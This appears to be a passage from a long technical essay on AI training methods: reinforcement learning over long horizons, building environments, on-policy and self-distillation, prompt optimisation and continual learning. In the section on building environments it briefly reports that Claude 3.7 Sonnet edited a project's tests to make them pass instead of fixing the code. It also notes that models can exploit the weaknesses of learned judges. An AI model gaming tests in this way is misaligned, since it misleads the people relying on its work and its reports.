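The blogger Sean Goedecke proposed three other explanations in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?* (2026). One is that labs waste less compute than they used to. He repeats a story that OpenAI's initial GPT-4 training run added up many small numbers with too little precision, which can badly distort the total. Fixing such a mistake might make up for the extra compute that longer tasks need. Experiments by Khatri and colleagues support this in principle, because more precise arithmetic in one layer raised their estimated ceiling by nine points. It is unknown whether such fixes together reduce the labs' compute use by a factor of 10 or 100, and the published gains from removing idle time are only about twofold.

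Goedecke also suggests that progress may have slowed without people noticing, because it is hard to judge a model that knows more than you do. That difficulty is a good reason to distrust impressions, but it can't explain why benchmark scores rose faster after reasoning models arrived.

Goedecke suggests that models have picked up traits such as persistence. In a well-known test, researchers asked models to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the number of moves grows quickly with the number of disks. Goedecke says the models failed because they gave up on working through hundreds of moves, although they could easily have written a program to do it. A model that learns not to give up can apply that habit to tasks much longer than the ones it trained on. No one has shown that persistence explains the jump in agents' abilities in late 2025, but that explanation fits the evidence that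 RL can greatly improve a model by changing a small number of decisions.

Small improvements in reliability can also make a large difference to long tasks. *Long-Horizon Execution* (2025), a blog post about a preprint on this effect, gives a simple formula. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the longest task it can finish with probability s has

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. At 99% per step, a model has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of finishing one with 693 steps. The formula assumes that steps are independent and that one mistake ruins the attempt. Real agents can often notice a mistake and fix it, which is another skill they can practise on short tasks.

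Lambert thought labs were already training on the parts of long tasks. OpenAI's Deep Research is an agent that uses millions of tokens to write one report, and OpenAI said it had trained the agent on browsing and programming tasks with the same methods as o1. Lambert took this to mean that RL made the individual skills more reliable, and that prompting and longer running times then let the agent combine them to do long tasks.

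Short tasks also give more information for the same amount of work when a program can check each step. One attempt at the 69-step task gives at most 1 bit. If the model attempts the 69 steps separately and has a 99% pass rate on each, each step gives about 0.08 bits, for a total of about 5.6 bits.

This is probably the largest part of the answer to Patel's puzzle, because the puzzle rests on the assumption that a model must train on tasks as long as the ones it will do. A less encouraging possibility, raised by a commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, is that progress sped up because RL compute was rapidly catching up with pretraining compute, which can happen only once. If so, long tasks were already making RL less efficient, and the extra compute hid the loss.

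### Tasks that a model can repeat

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from June 2026, Dwarkesh Patel argues that a task must be repeatable as well as checkable. Coding is both. A developer can make a thousand identical copies of a software project with a missing feature and have a different agent try to add it to each copy. The attempts run in parallel and differ only in what the agents do, so the training program can identify which choices led to success.

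Ordering something from a website is just as easy to check, but the shop will notice a thousand agents using the same checkout and block them. Dylan Patel and AJ describe other obstacles, including tests meant to keep out bots, browser connections that have to stay open for hours, and screenshots that use a lot of memory. Dwarkesh Patel thought these difficulties helped explain why computer use had improved much more slowly than coding by June 2026, but he expected it to improve quickly once AI could build accurate copies of common apps.

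A court case also has a clear outcome, but it may take years, and a lawyer can't go back and try the same case with a different opening argument. Running a business is similar. The market changes while the business grows, and if it succeeds, nobody can rerun those years a thousand times to find out which decisions mattered. Laboratory work falls in between, because a lab can repeat an experiment but can't make cells grow faster.

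Patel's argument applies most directly to methods such as GRPO, which compare several attempts at the same task. Developers can avoid the need for several attempts. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents with one attempt per task, and a critic can estimate how well an attempt should have gone without comparing it with others. A model that learns little from each attempt still needs a great many of them. Although a model can read about plenty of past court cases, it can't learn from them what would have happened if it had argued differently.

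### Building environments

For each environment, somebody has to write the tasks, set up the software and tools, and write a scoring program. The environment has to respond quickly, or the agent spends much of its attempt waiting. It also has to survive crashes and run many attempts at once without interference between them. If a container fails mid-attempt, the model may get a low score for good work. Solar Open 2's developers filter out such attempts so that the model doesn't learn from false penalties.

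The scoring program is often the hardest part. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited a project's tests to make them pass instead of fixing the code. Dylan Patel and AJ said engineers often discover loopholes like this only after a model has exploited them. They expected labs to need environments for hundreds of specialised fields, and reported that labs were hiring people with science doctorates to write questions and scoring guides.

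Companies now specialise in this work. Dwarkesh Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a supply chain of firms that build environments for skills such as using a browser or making financial models in Excel. General Reasoning offers more than 350 environments through one service.

The compute used to train on an environment is a separate cost. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that training on one hard software task might take $10 to $1,000 of compute, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. A reader thought this estimate was 10 to 100 times too low and suggested about 10,000 attempts, which would cost $1,000 to $10,000 at the same prices. Even at $1,000 per task, 10,000 tasks would cost $10 million, which a leading lab can afford. These prices are for short attempts, and a task that takes 100 times as many tokens would cost roughly 100 times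 as much.

AI can already do some of the work of building environments. DeepSeek, for example, has used its own model to write tasks. Copying an app is also a good coding exercise, as Dwarkesh Patel notes, so a lab can train a model to build environments. One reader of Redwood's estimate thought that models able to build environments for their successors could speed up progress considerably, but its author apparently thought that models were years away from building difficult ones by themselves.

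Whether a simulated environment is accurate enough to train on probably depends on what it imitates. A program can compare a copied app with the original, and an AI model can keep correcting the copy until the two behave alike. A simulated jury is much harder to check. A model trained on an inaccurate one might become very good at persuading simulated jurors without getting any better at persuading real ones.

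### Whether skills spread to open-ended work

Labs don't need an environment for every job if skills learned on short, checkable tasks carry over to longer and less defined ones. Patel describes this as the labs' main bet. After enough practice on varied tasks, a model might learn to plan, recover from mistakes and make sense of unfamiliar problems, and then use those skills to run a business it never practiced running in simulation.

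There is some evidence for this. *Don't Let Gains FADE* found that training on some software tasks improves performance on others. Dylan Patel and AJ give the example of o3, which could work out where a photograph was taken although OpenAI hadn't explicitly trained it to. The rapid rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index is stronger evidence, because people judge the work and much of it has no single correct answer. But the index's freelance projects come with a brief, and improved pretraining may also have raised the scores.

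Patel is doubtful, partly because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that models may get worse when they work with much longer contexts than they trained on. If skills don't always carry over from short sessions to long ones, they may not carry over from office tasks to building a company. Patel admits this may be reading too much into the remark. Longer contexts also put new demands on a model's memory, so the problem could be partly technical.

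General Reasoning's KellyBench tests models on a long task. They build systems for betting on a Premier League football season, starting with £100,000 in a simulation based on historical odds. In the results Taylor presented in 2026, every leading model lost money on average. Taylor blamed training that concentrates on coding and other well-defined procedures. But most people who bet on football also lose money, so the results don't show whether the models are weak at long tasks or bookmakers are just hard to beat.

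Research is a fairer test, since human experts can do it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in November that they saw a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they asked leading agents to carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. These first results are few, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with better models. A few rejected papers can show that agents fall short today, but not whether the gap is growing. Even if it is, open-ended work could be improving quickly, with checkable work improving faster.

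How long attempts take and whether they can be repeated would matter much more if skills don't transfer between tasks. A lab that wanted a model to win court cases would then have to train it on court cases, at the pace of the courts. Lambert was slightly pessimistic about training on such tasks, which he compared to robotics, where RL on whole tasks is not the leading method. Patel expects models to get this experience from the real jobs people give them, where they may have only one attempt to learn from.

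## Faster ways to train the same kind of model

When attempts are slow or scarce, a developer can try to get more information from each one than a single pass or fail. On-policy distillation, which DeepSeek runs after RL, does this by scoring every token. The model in training, the student, makes an attempt, and a second model, the teacher, computes how likely it would have been to write each token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

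Older forms of distillation train the student on text that the teacher wrote. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, from October 2025, compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games seldom reach the positions a beginner gets into, so the student never learns to recover from its own mistakes. RL is like playing without a coach and finding out only who won, while on-policy distillation is like having a strong player grade each move.

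### How the token scores work

The score for each token is

score = log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token)

where both probabilities depend on the prompt and on everything the student has written so far. The average score over all the tokens the student might write next is the negative of the reverse KL divergence:

D_KL(π_student ‖ π_teacher) = Σ π_student(v) · log [π_student(v) / π_teacher(v)]

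The sum is over every token v in the vocabulary. The drift penalty in RLHF uses the same measure, but compares the model with the frozen copy instead of the teacher. A developer whose RL code already has that penalty can therefore switch to distillation by changing about one line.

Suppose the prompt is "What is 2 + 3 × 4?" and the student writes "5 × 4 = 20". The table treats this answer as three tokens, with invented probabilities.

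| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 3% | −3.00 |
| × 4 | 80% | 90% | +0.12 |
| = 20 | 90% | 95% | +0.05 |

The token where the student mistakenly added before multiplying gets nearly all of the penalty. The wrong answer, 20, gets a slightly positive score because it follows naturally from "5 × 4". GRPO would have given all three tokens the same negative score.

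Thinking Machines saw this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student, with 4 billion weights, treated the question as arithmetic and failed to account for the ice melting. The teacher, with 235 billion weights, penalised the tokens that began the misleading phrases but not the final answer.

The teacher model scores the student's attempt in one pass, which takes much less time than generating the same text token by token. Its scores don't depend on how the attempt ends, so the student can also learn from an unfinished one. Long attempts should therefore delay distillation much less than they delay RL.

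### What the savings measure

Alibaba's Qwen3 team compared RL with on-policy distillation on a model with 8 billion weights. Both runs started from a version of the model already trained on a teacher model's answers.

| Further training | Processor-hours | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 55.0% | 55.6% |
| RL | 17,920 | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| On-policy distillation | 1,800 | 74.4% | 63.3% |

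Distillation gave better results with a tenth of the processor time. Thinking Machines then ran a similar experiment on the 8-billion-weight base model. Supervised training on 400,000 prompts brought it to 60% on AIME, and about 150 updates of on-policy distillation raised that to 70%. The company estimates that reaching 70% with more supervised training would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute, but this estimate extends a trend from 400,000 prompts to 2 million.

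These comparisons start after someone has trained a better model to act as the teacher. In another experiment, Thinking Machines trained the 8-billion-weight base model with RL on mathematics, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. With that teacher, the copy reached the same AIME score in fewer than 10 updates, while RL had taken 70. Distillation also worked with shorter attempts and smaller batches, so in total it used 50 to 100 times less compute than RL.

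If the RL run uses 100 units of compute, distillation uses another 1 or 2. A developer who wants the skill for the first time needs both, for a total of 101 or 102. According to Thinking Machines, RL uses most of its compute to search for a good strategy, while distillation only has to copy the strategy that RL found. The saving of 50 to 100 times therefore applies only to copying a strategy and doesn't reduce the compute needed to find one, which is what Ord complains about.

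Low-compute copying is still useful to a developer that makes models in several sizes, because the developer can run RL on one and distil the result into the others. *Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) tests this with a 12-billion-weight translation model as the teacher. The smaller students came close to models of their own size that had been through the full post-training, but didn't consistently match them.

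### How developers use it

DeepSeek used to finish training by running RL on many kinds of task at once. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation has "entirely replaced" this stage. DeepSeek now trains separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, using supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO. More than ten of these specialists then teach a single student, which learns mainly from the specialist relevant to each prompt.

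Other developers have adopted much the same recipe. *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven specialists that each teach the student in their own field. During this stage, the student gets no reward for correct answers and learns only from the teachers' probabilities. *Kimi K3* (2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes RL for a model with 2.8 trillion weights on general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. According to Diogenes / Oratis's study notes on that report, also titled *Kimi K3*, Moonshot trained nine experts this way and then combined them by on-policy distillation. Fu, Huang and colleagues write that the developers of Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 also report using this method or a close variant.

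On-policy distillation works on very large models, and several leading developers of open models rely on it. The leading American labs publish too little about their training to show whether they do the same. In the recipes from DeepSeek and Moonshot, RL still produces the skills, and distillation combines them in one model. This student model may end up better overall than any of its teachers, but in each field it is learning to match a specialist that RL has already trained. The main gain in speed may come from letting different teams train their specialists at the same time.

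DeepSeek says its method avoids the performance loss that often comes from mixed RL or from merging the specialists' weights directly. The advantage may be small on average. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) cites a comparison of all three approaches in which average scores differed by at most 1.4 points, although scores on single benchmarks differed by up to 8.6 points.

Developers also disagree about how much of the teacher's output to use. Motif 3's developers use only the teacher's probability for the token the student wrote, which takes little computation but gives a noisy score. Suppose that in the arithmetic example the student gives "5" a probability of 60% and "2" a probability of 40%, while the teacher gives them 3% and 97%. The score is −3.0 if the student writes "5" and +0.89 if it writes "2", so a single attempt never gives the average score of −1.44.

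DeepSeek found that such noise often makes training unstable, so it compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. Storing one teacher's probabilities at two bytes each would take 200 gigabytes for a million-token attempt and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. DeepSeek instead stores a much smaller set of numbers from the teacher's last layer and recalculates the probabilities when it needs them.

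### When the teacher's scores mislead

A teacher's score measures how likely the teacher is to write a token, and the most likely token may be wrong. *Verify Before You Distill* (2026), by the AllSpark Team, warns that a confidently wrong teacher pushes the student strongly in the wrong direction. The team's method checks whether the teacher is reliable on a prompt before using its scores. It beat ordinary on-policy distillation in mathematics, coding and instruction following, with students of 4 billion and 35 billion weights. The check added little overhead because the teacher's processors were otherwise idle most of the time; in one run, their utilisation rose from 9.8% to 78.9%. But the method needs tasks with checkable answers, a requirement that also limits RLVR.

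A teacher model with higher test scores doesn't always help the student. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that distillation works only if the two models reason in compatible ways and the teacher can do something the student hasn't already seen in training. The student also needs some chance of writing what the teacher would write. Thinking Machines points out that a model with no knowledge of a subject may give the right tokens a probability of about zero, so it needs supervised training on that subject first.

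Early errors cause a different problem. Once the student makes a mistake the teacher would never make, the teacher is predicting how flawed text continues. Its scores may then reward the student for continuing consistently with the mistake, as with "= 20" in the table. If the mistake comes 2,000 tokens into a 100,000-token attempt, most of the scores could be of little use. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a blog post about the research by Fu and colleagues, says that scoring only the sampled tokens is surprisingly brittle on long tasks.

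Dwarkesh Patel mentions trajectory-refined distillation as a possible fix in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. The teacher rewrites the student's attempt correctly from the error onwards, which gives the student something useful to learn from. This loses some of the efficiency gain, because the teacher has to write text as well as read it.

Developers could also score the steps of an attempt directly, using a process reward model trained to judge each step in a chain of reasoning. Such a model can mark a step as wrong even if it follows naturally from an earlier mistake. Thinking Machines treats its distillation results as evidence that scoring every step could make RL about ten times as efficient, but adds that RL with such scores is generally difficult. Like any learned judge, a process reward model has weaknesses that the model being trained can learn to exploit.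 In distillation, the student can score well only by behaving as its teacher would, though this doesn't help if the teacher itself behaves badly.

### A model as its own teacher

A developer training the most capable model in the world has no stronger model to use as a teacher. Self-distillation avoids this problem by using the same model as both teacher and student, and giving the teacher information that the student doesn't have.

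In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, for example, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) asked a model with 8 billion weights for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model wrote code that counts up to n + 1, which in Python includes n. The feedback was "Don't include n." With that feedback in its context, the same model gave a much lower probability to the part of the code that included n. If the probability of "+ 1" fell from 80% to 5%, its score would be log(0.05 / 0.80), or −2.8, while the rest of the code would keep scores near zero.

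The feedback can be an error message, a failed test or a successful attempt at the same problem. The method, SDPO, only recomputes the probabilities of the original attempt with the feedback added. The teacher doesn't have to write a corrected answer, so each update takes little longer than with GRPO. Unlike GRPO, SDPO also lets the model learn when every attempt at a problem has failed, because the error messages still differ.

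The researchers tested SDPO on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, using Qwen3-8B. The model solved 27.9% before training, 41.2% after training with an improved version of GRPO, and 48.8% after training with SDPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the attempts. Part of the gain came from the feedback itself, since SDPO still beat GRPO, but by less, when they averaged the token scores into one number per attempt.

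SDPO also worked on science questions where answers were only marked right or wrong. It used correct attempts as feedback for incorrect ones. On chemistry questions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with SDPO for 50 minutes matched the score it reached after five hours with GRPO. Its answers were also up to 11 times shorter than with GRPO. Shorter answers take less time to generate, so SDPO reduces training time as well as the number of attempts.

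SDPO did less well in biology. After one hour, it had brought Qwen3-8B to 50.6%, compared with 35.1% for GRPO, but after five hours GRPO was ahead by 59.9% to 56.8%. A method that learns faster at first may level off sooner, a danger Khatri and colleagues also found when comparing RL recipes in short runs.

Self-distillation needs no separate reward model, but it needs information from outside the model being trained. Someone has to run the code to get an error message, and a checker has to identify which attempts were correct before one can serve as an example. The model must also be good enough to use the feedback. SDPO's advantage over GRPO grew with model size in the Qwen3 family, and SDPO did worse than GRPO on an older model with 1.5 billion weights.

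That trend is encouraging for developers of large models, but the largest model in the Qwen3 comparison had 8 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has about 350 times as many. The student surpassed its original teacher in these experiments. Updating the teacher along with the student helped a little, but training eventually broke down when the teacher copied the student's latest weights. The best results came from a teacher that stayed close to its starting point.

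LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes a self-distillation run on a larger model, with 35 billion weights. Without any reward for correct answers, the student learned to reason more briefly and performed about as well as before. The technique can therefore run at that size, but shortening a model's reasoning is much easier than teaching it to solve harder problems. The specialists that DeepSeek and Moonshot use as teachers don't show that self-distillation can do that either, because they learned their skills through RL.

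### Rewriting the prompt instead of the weights

A model can also read the feedback and write down what it learned. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) improves a model's prompt without changing its weights. Its program tries a prompt on a few tasks and records the model's reasoning, tool calls and any error messages. A language model reads this record, works out what went wrong and proposes a better prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same few tasks, the program tests it on a larger set and adds it to a pool. The program keeps any prompt that is the best on at least one task, because the search tended to get stuck when it always built on the prompt with the highest average score.

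One of these prompts, for a system that answers questions by searching twice, began as a one-line request for a search query. By the end it was a page of advice, such as looking for what the first search had missed and not repeating the original question.

Across six kinds of task, GEPA raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 45.2 to 54.9, using an average of about 3,900 attempts per task. GRPO raised it to 48.9 using 24,000. The figure of up to 35 times fewer attempts in the paper's abstract comes from a test of instruction following, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 attempts, but that prompt raised the score by less than two points. GEPA's largest gain was 20 points, on questions that require several searches.

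GRPO did better on AIME, raising the score from 27.3% to 38.0%, while GEPA reached 32.0%. Good instructions can tell a model what a task requires, but they may help less when the model understands the task and lacks the skill. The GRPO runs also used only 24,000 attempts, compared with 5.3 million for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, so GEPA's lead doesn't show which method would do better with a large budget.

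Patel has a more basic objection to learning through notes. If each new saxophone student read the previous student's notes and then picked up the instrument for the first time, none would learn to play well. GEPA's results suggest his objection is too pessimistic for tasks where much of the difficulty is knowing what to do. Written lessons can even help a different model. Prompts GEPA developed on Qwen3-8B raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini by 9 points.

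Because GEPA doesn't change the weights, companies can use it on models they aren't allowed to train. It therefore speeds up adapting existing models more than developing new ones. The recipes from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Motif 3's developers all change the weights.

### Learning from demonstrations and work sessions

Many jobs come with worked examples but no automatic way to check the results. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train on such examples, using the same model as both teacher and student. The student attempts a task, and the teacher, which has been shown an expert's demonstration, scores the attempt. On a test of choosing the correct software tool, a model with 7 billion weights got 42% right without demonstrations and 100% with them, so it was a good teacher for itself. Its answers with demonstrations also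 stayed close to what it would normally write, which should limit forgetting.

In one experiment, a model learned through self-distillation about natural disasters from 2025, after its knowledge cutoff. It answered 89% of direct questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after ordinary supervised training on questions and answers. For indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid, it got 98% right, compared with 80% after supervised training. In another experiment, a model learned three skills in turn. With self-distillation it kept the earlier skills while learning new ones, but with supervised training each skill faded once training on the next began.

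Shenfeld and colleagues describe their method as a complement to RL, since it learns from demonstrations without a reward. It needs about 2.5 times the compute of supervised training and takes four times as long. On a model with 3 billion weights it did worse than supervised training, but it beat it by 4 points at 7 billion and by 7 points at 14 billion. The trained model sometimes used phrases such as "Based on the text" when it had been given no text. It was also hard to use the method to turn a model that doesn't reason step by step into one that does, so the method seems better suited to adding knowledge or a narrow skill than to changing how a model works.

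Thinking Machines tried a simpler way to add knowledge without losing skills. It trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents mixed with chat data, then used distillation on general chat prompts, with the original model as the teacher. The first stage raised the model's score on questions about the company from 18% to 36%, but lowered its score for following instructions from 85% to 79%. Distillation raised the instruction-following score to 83% and the company score to 41%. When Shenfeld and colleagues tried this kind of repair after supervised training, it restored only some of the lost abilities.

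Patel proposes applying self-distillation to whole work sessions. After a week on a project, a model may have learned how the organisation works and which mistakes to avoid, but this knowledge is only in its context. The developer could use the experienced model as a teacher and train the original weights to make the same predictions without the week of context. Training on the session's transcript would be a poor substitute, because people don't get better at their jobs by memorising everything that happened.

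This wouldn't require a check on every task, but the model would have to draw the right lessons from the session. If it wrongly concluded that a client prefers one supplier, self-distillation would make the mistake permanent. Patel suggests that users might give a thumbs up or thumbs down at the end of the week, and only approved sessions would change the weights. That is again an outside reward, very easy to collect but crude, since a good week can include some bad lessons.

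No published result shows this working on a week of real office work. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from user conversations to future research. Today's online learning mostly uses data from many people to train one model on the same narrow task. Cursor, for example, uses more than 400 million requests a day to teach its code-completion model which suggested edits users accept.

Hübotter and colleagues ran a small experiment that comes closer. They gave a model one very hard programming problem and used SDPO to update its weights after each attempt, based on the feedback. The model needed about a third as many attempts to reach the same chance of finding a solution as when it guessed repeatedly or kept its earlier attempts in context. It had no correct solution to learn from until it found one, so this is some of the better evidence that self-distillation can take a model beyond what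 it could already do. But the model only had to learn about one problem, and a program could check whether it had solved it.

Patel also describes a more speculative method called dreaming, in which a model builds simulations of the work it has seen and practises in them. He compares this with EfficientZero, a game-playing program that would probably beat a human novice at an unfamiliar Atari game after each had played it for two hours. EfficientZero plays dozens of simulated games for each step in the real one. A language model that learned this way might need much less real experience, but it would use far more compute, and it would first have to simulate an office or a market well enough for the practice to help.

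## Designs that keep learning while in use

People need far less experience than language models to learn most things, so learning much faster must be possible. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million words between birth and adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash trained on 45 trillion tokens, about 225,000 times the number of words a person takes in by adulthood.

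People learn physical skills quickly too. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data for their self-driving cars, even if the teenager's first 16 years count as training.

### Whether the comparison is fair

One objection is that evolution did most of the training before birth. Patel answers that the human genome is about 3 gigabytes, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so the genome is too small to hold anything like a trained network. It could hold a good learning procedure, which the brain applies to a lifetime of experience. This should encourage researchers looking for a better algorithm, although evolution took a very long time to find one.

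Evolution also can't explain why a model that has finished pretraining still needs so many examples of each new skill. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, but Patel says a model trained with GRPO makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task. The published runs described earlier used 16 or 32 attempts per problem at a time, still many more than a student needs.

Children also learn by seeing and touching. Patel thinks counting this would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens and reduce the gap with DeepSeek's model to between 450 and 4,500 times. But people born blind or deaf miss much of this data and are just as intelligent, so Patel doubts that this data explains much.

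A larger network might learn more from the same data. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and Patel puts leading models at roughly 5 trillion weights. The Chinchilla scaling laws, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, predict a model's loss from its number of weights N and its number of training tokens D:

loss = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

E, A and B are constants. The second term is the loss from having too few weights, and the third is the loss from having too little data. An infinitely large network would remove only the second term. Compared with a model that splits its compute optimally between size and data, it would reach the same loss with about 8.5 times less data, which Patel rounds to 10. Larger networks trained by current methods therefore can't close a gap of 450 times, let alone 225,000.

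It may be fairer to compare a person with a trained model. Developers pay for training once and spread the cost over billions of sessions, so wasteful training matters less if the model learns quickly within each session. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on ways to update models in use, says that models can pick up a new notation or writing style from a few examples, often about as efficiently as people. On this view, pretraining takes the place of evolution and school, and the model should be judged by how well it learns a job.

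### Patel's dilemma

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argued that the way developers train models is evidence that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not close. He used AGI to mean AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. If models will soon learn on the job, there is little point in paying to train them specifically in web browsing or Excel. If they won't, AGI is not close, because most jobs depend on knowledge that workers can only pick up on the job.

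Patel illustrates this with a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. The researcher replied that developers could easily train a model to do that. Patel thought this missed the point, because another laboratory prepares its slides differently and has other small tasks. He argued that nobody wants to build a training program for each task, while a human worker learns them from a few corrections.

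Developers might reply that they only need to automate AI research, and the automated researchers can then find a better way to learn. Patel found it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that had defeated people for decades. He also pointed out that an AI researcher doesn't need to make consultants' PowerPoint slides, yet labs were training models to make them. Developers might also reply that teaching a model common skills once is more efficient than having it relearn them for every customer. Patel agreed for skills such as using a browser, but not for knowledge of how a particular company works.

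The dilemma is less useful for predicting progress short of AGI. A model can do a lot of valuable work with broad training and whatever it learns within a session. Agents' scores on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index rose steeply within about a year, although the leading models kept their weights fixed after release. These projects require less knowledge of a particular workplace than most jobs do, but the lack of lasting learning on the job didn't prevent large gains.

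### What learning in context costs

Models learn within a session by storing what they read. For every token, each layer of a transformer saves two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The model uses them to find relevant earlier text when it processes later tokens. Developers call this store the KV cache.

Patel compares its size with what training stores in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, adds 320 kilobytes to its cache for each token, or about 2.6 million bits. Its 70 billion weights take up 16 bits each, and it trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the weights have room for

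70 billion × 16 / 15 trillion ≈ 0.075 bits per training token

The cache therefore uses about 35 million times as much storage per token. Much of a cache may be redundant, so this ratio doesn't measure the difference in useful knowledge. But it helps explain why a model can use a fact it has read once in a session, yet may need many examples to learn it in training.

It also means that long sessions need a lot of memory. A million tokens would take up 320 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the model's own weights. Patel notes that people often say new employees aren't worth their pay until they have worked for six months or more. At 2,000 words an hour, six months of eight-hour days comes to about 2 million words, or 640 gigabytes. An agent would also have to store its own reasoning and tool output, so the real total would be much higher. Newer architectures such as DeepSeek's need far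 less memory per token, but the cache still grows with everything the model reads.

Most products get around this by saving notes outside the model. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes how assistants summarise past conversations into a user profile, coding agents load a file of instructions at the start of each session, and a program condenses the session when it gets too long. *When Memories Get Good* proposes using RL to train models to write notes that help them in later sessions, with a penalty for length. This would reward a model both for writing good notes and for understanding them. The method had not been tested when it was proposed, and it might lead to notes too dense for people to read.

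### Whether a frozen model can learn new concepts

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that a model can understand new ideas only by changing its weights. If he is right, longer contexts and better notes won't be enough. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate what people write, including people who are learning. But a person's brain changes as they learn, while the model has to imitate the result with fixed weights, using only the temporary numbers it computes as it reads. Byrnes considers this impossible when the learner has gone through millions of updates.

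Byrnes proposes a thought experiment in which developers remove everything related to linear algebra from a model's training data, then put several linear algebra textbooks in its context and ask difficult questions that the books don't answer directly. He predicts that the model would fail. A sentence about eigenvectors makes no sense without matrix multiplication, which makes no sense without matrices, and the model has to interpret all of this in one pass through its layers before it writes a token. It starts the next pass with the same weights, so the textbooks and its own notes are as hard to understand as before. A student with the same books would slowly change how they think, and after a few weeks the sentence about eigenvectors would make sense.

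A commenter replied that writing notes removes the limit on the number of steps. One pass through a model with 80 layers allows 80 sequential steps of computation. If the model writes 1,000 tokens, each of which feeds into the next pass, it can do 80,000 steps. The commenter thought RL might teach a model to write explanations that its own early layers could use, and to notice when it had failed to understand something. The stored keys and values for those explanations would then do the job of updated weights.

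Byrnes answered that the notes are just more textbook material, and that no textbook could explain eigenvectors in one pass to a model that had never seen a matrix. Another reader pointed out that a model has to fit everything it worked out in a pass into a single token before its first layer can use it again. A third asked whether it might help to change the architecture so that the first layer can read the last layer's output for the previous token.

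The first commenter agreed that current models would fail the linear algebra test and that RL was an inefficient way to teach this kind of learning. But the commenter doubted that automating AI research would require inventing anything as deep as linear algebra, because the field already has well-developed concepts and plenty of easy improvements left.

Nobody has run the experiment, so Byrnes relies on indirect evidence. He says companies spend billions of dollars a year on pretraining data, models struggle with unusual private codebases, and mathematicians seem to agree that models haven't come up with useful new concepts. The last point is weaker now that models have produced major results in mathematics, although a model can solve a famous problem using concepts it already has. The argument is most convincing as a reason to doubt that longer contexts alone can replace all other learning.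 It doesn't rule out systems that change their weights. Byrnes says such a system might work, but the learning would come from the program that updates the weights, not from imitation.

### Training while reading

Test-time training updates a model's weights while it reads. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, start with a transformer that can look back only 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, the program checks how well the model predicted them and adjusts the weights:

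new weights = old weights − η × average gradient over the 1,000 tokens

The gradient measures how each weight affected the errors, and η sets the size of the adjustment. A text of 128,000 tokens leads to about 128 updates. By the end, the model can no longer access the opening pages, but they can still affect its predictions because reading them changed its weights.

The updates change only the MLP layers in the last quarter of the network's blocks. These layers process each token separately. Updating the attention layers as well made training unstable. To protect what the model learned in pretraining, the team added a second MLP layer to each of these blocks and kept its weights fixed.

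Ordinary pretraining doesn't prepare a model to learn while in use, because it optimizes the weights to predict text well as they are, not to improve quickly when updated. Tandon and colleagues therefore have the model practice updating its weights as it reads each training text, then adjust the starting weights to reduce the errors made along the way. In a small test with the attention layers removed, updates hardly helped without this preparation, but with it the model did almost as well as one with full attention.

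In the main result, from models with 3 billion weights, test-time training made good use of longer contexts and kept its loss below that of full attention. Other designs that use a fixed amount of compute per token fell behind as the context grew. At 128,000 tokens, test-time training was 2.7 times as fast as full attention, which processes every earlier token for each new one.

A model that compresses text into its weights recalls it imperfectly. It may keep the gist of a document but lose an account number on page three, which a transformer with full attention can look up because it stores every token. The experiment also started from the same weights for every text and measured how well the model predicted the next token. A model that learned this way at work might get better at predicting the company's emails without learning which of its decisions had been mistakes.

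### Layers with their own memory

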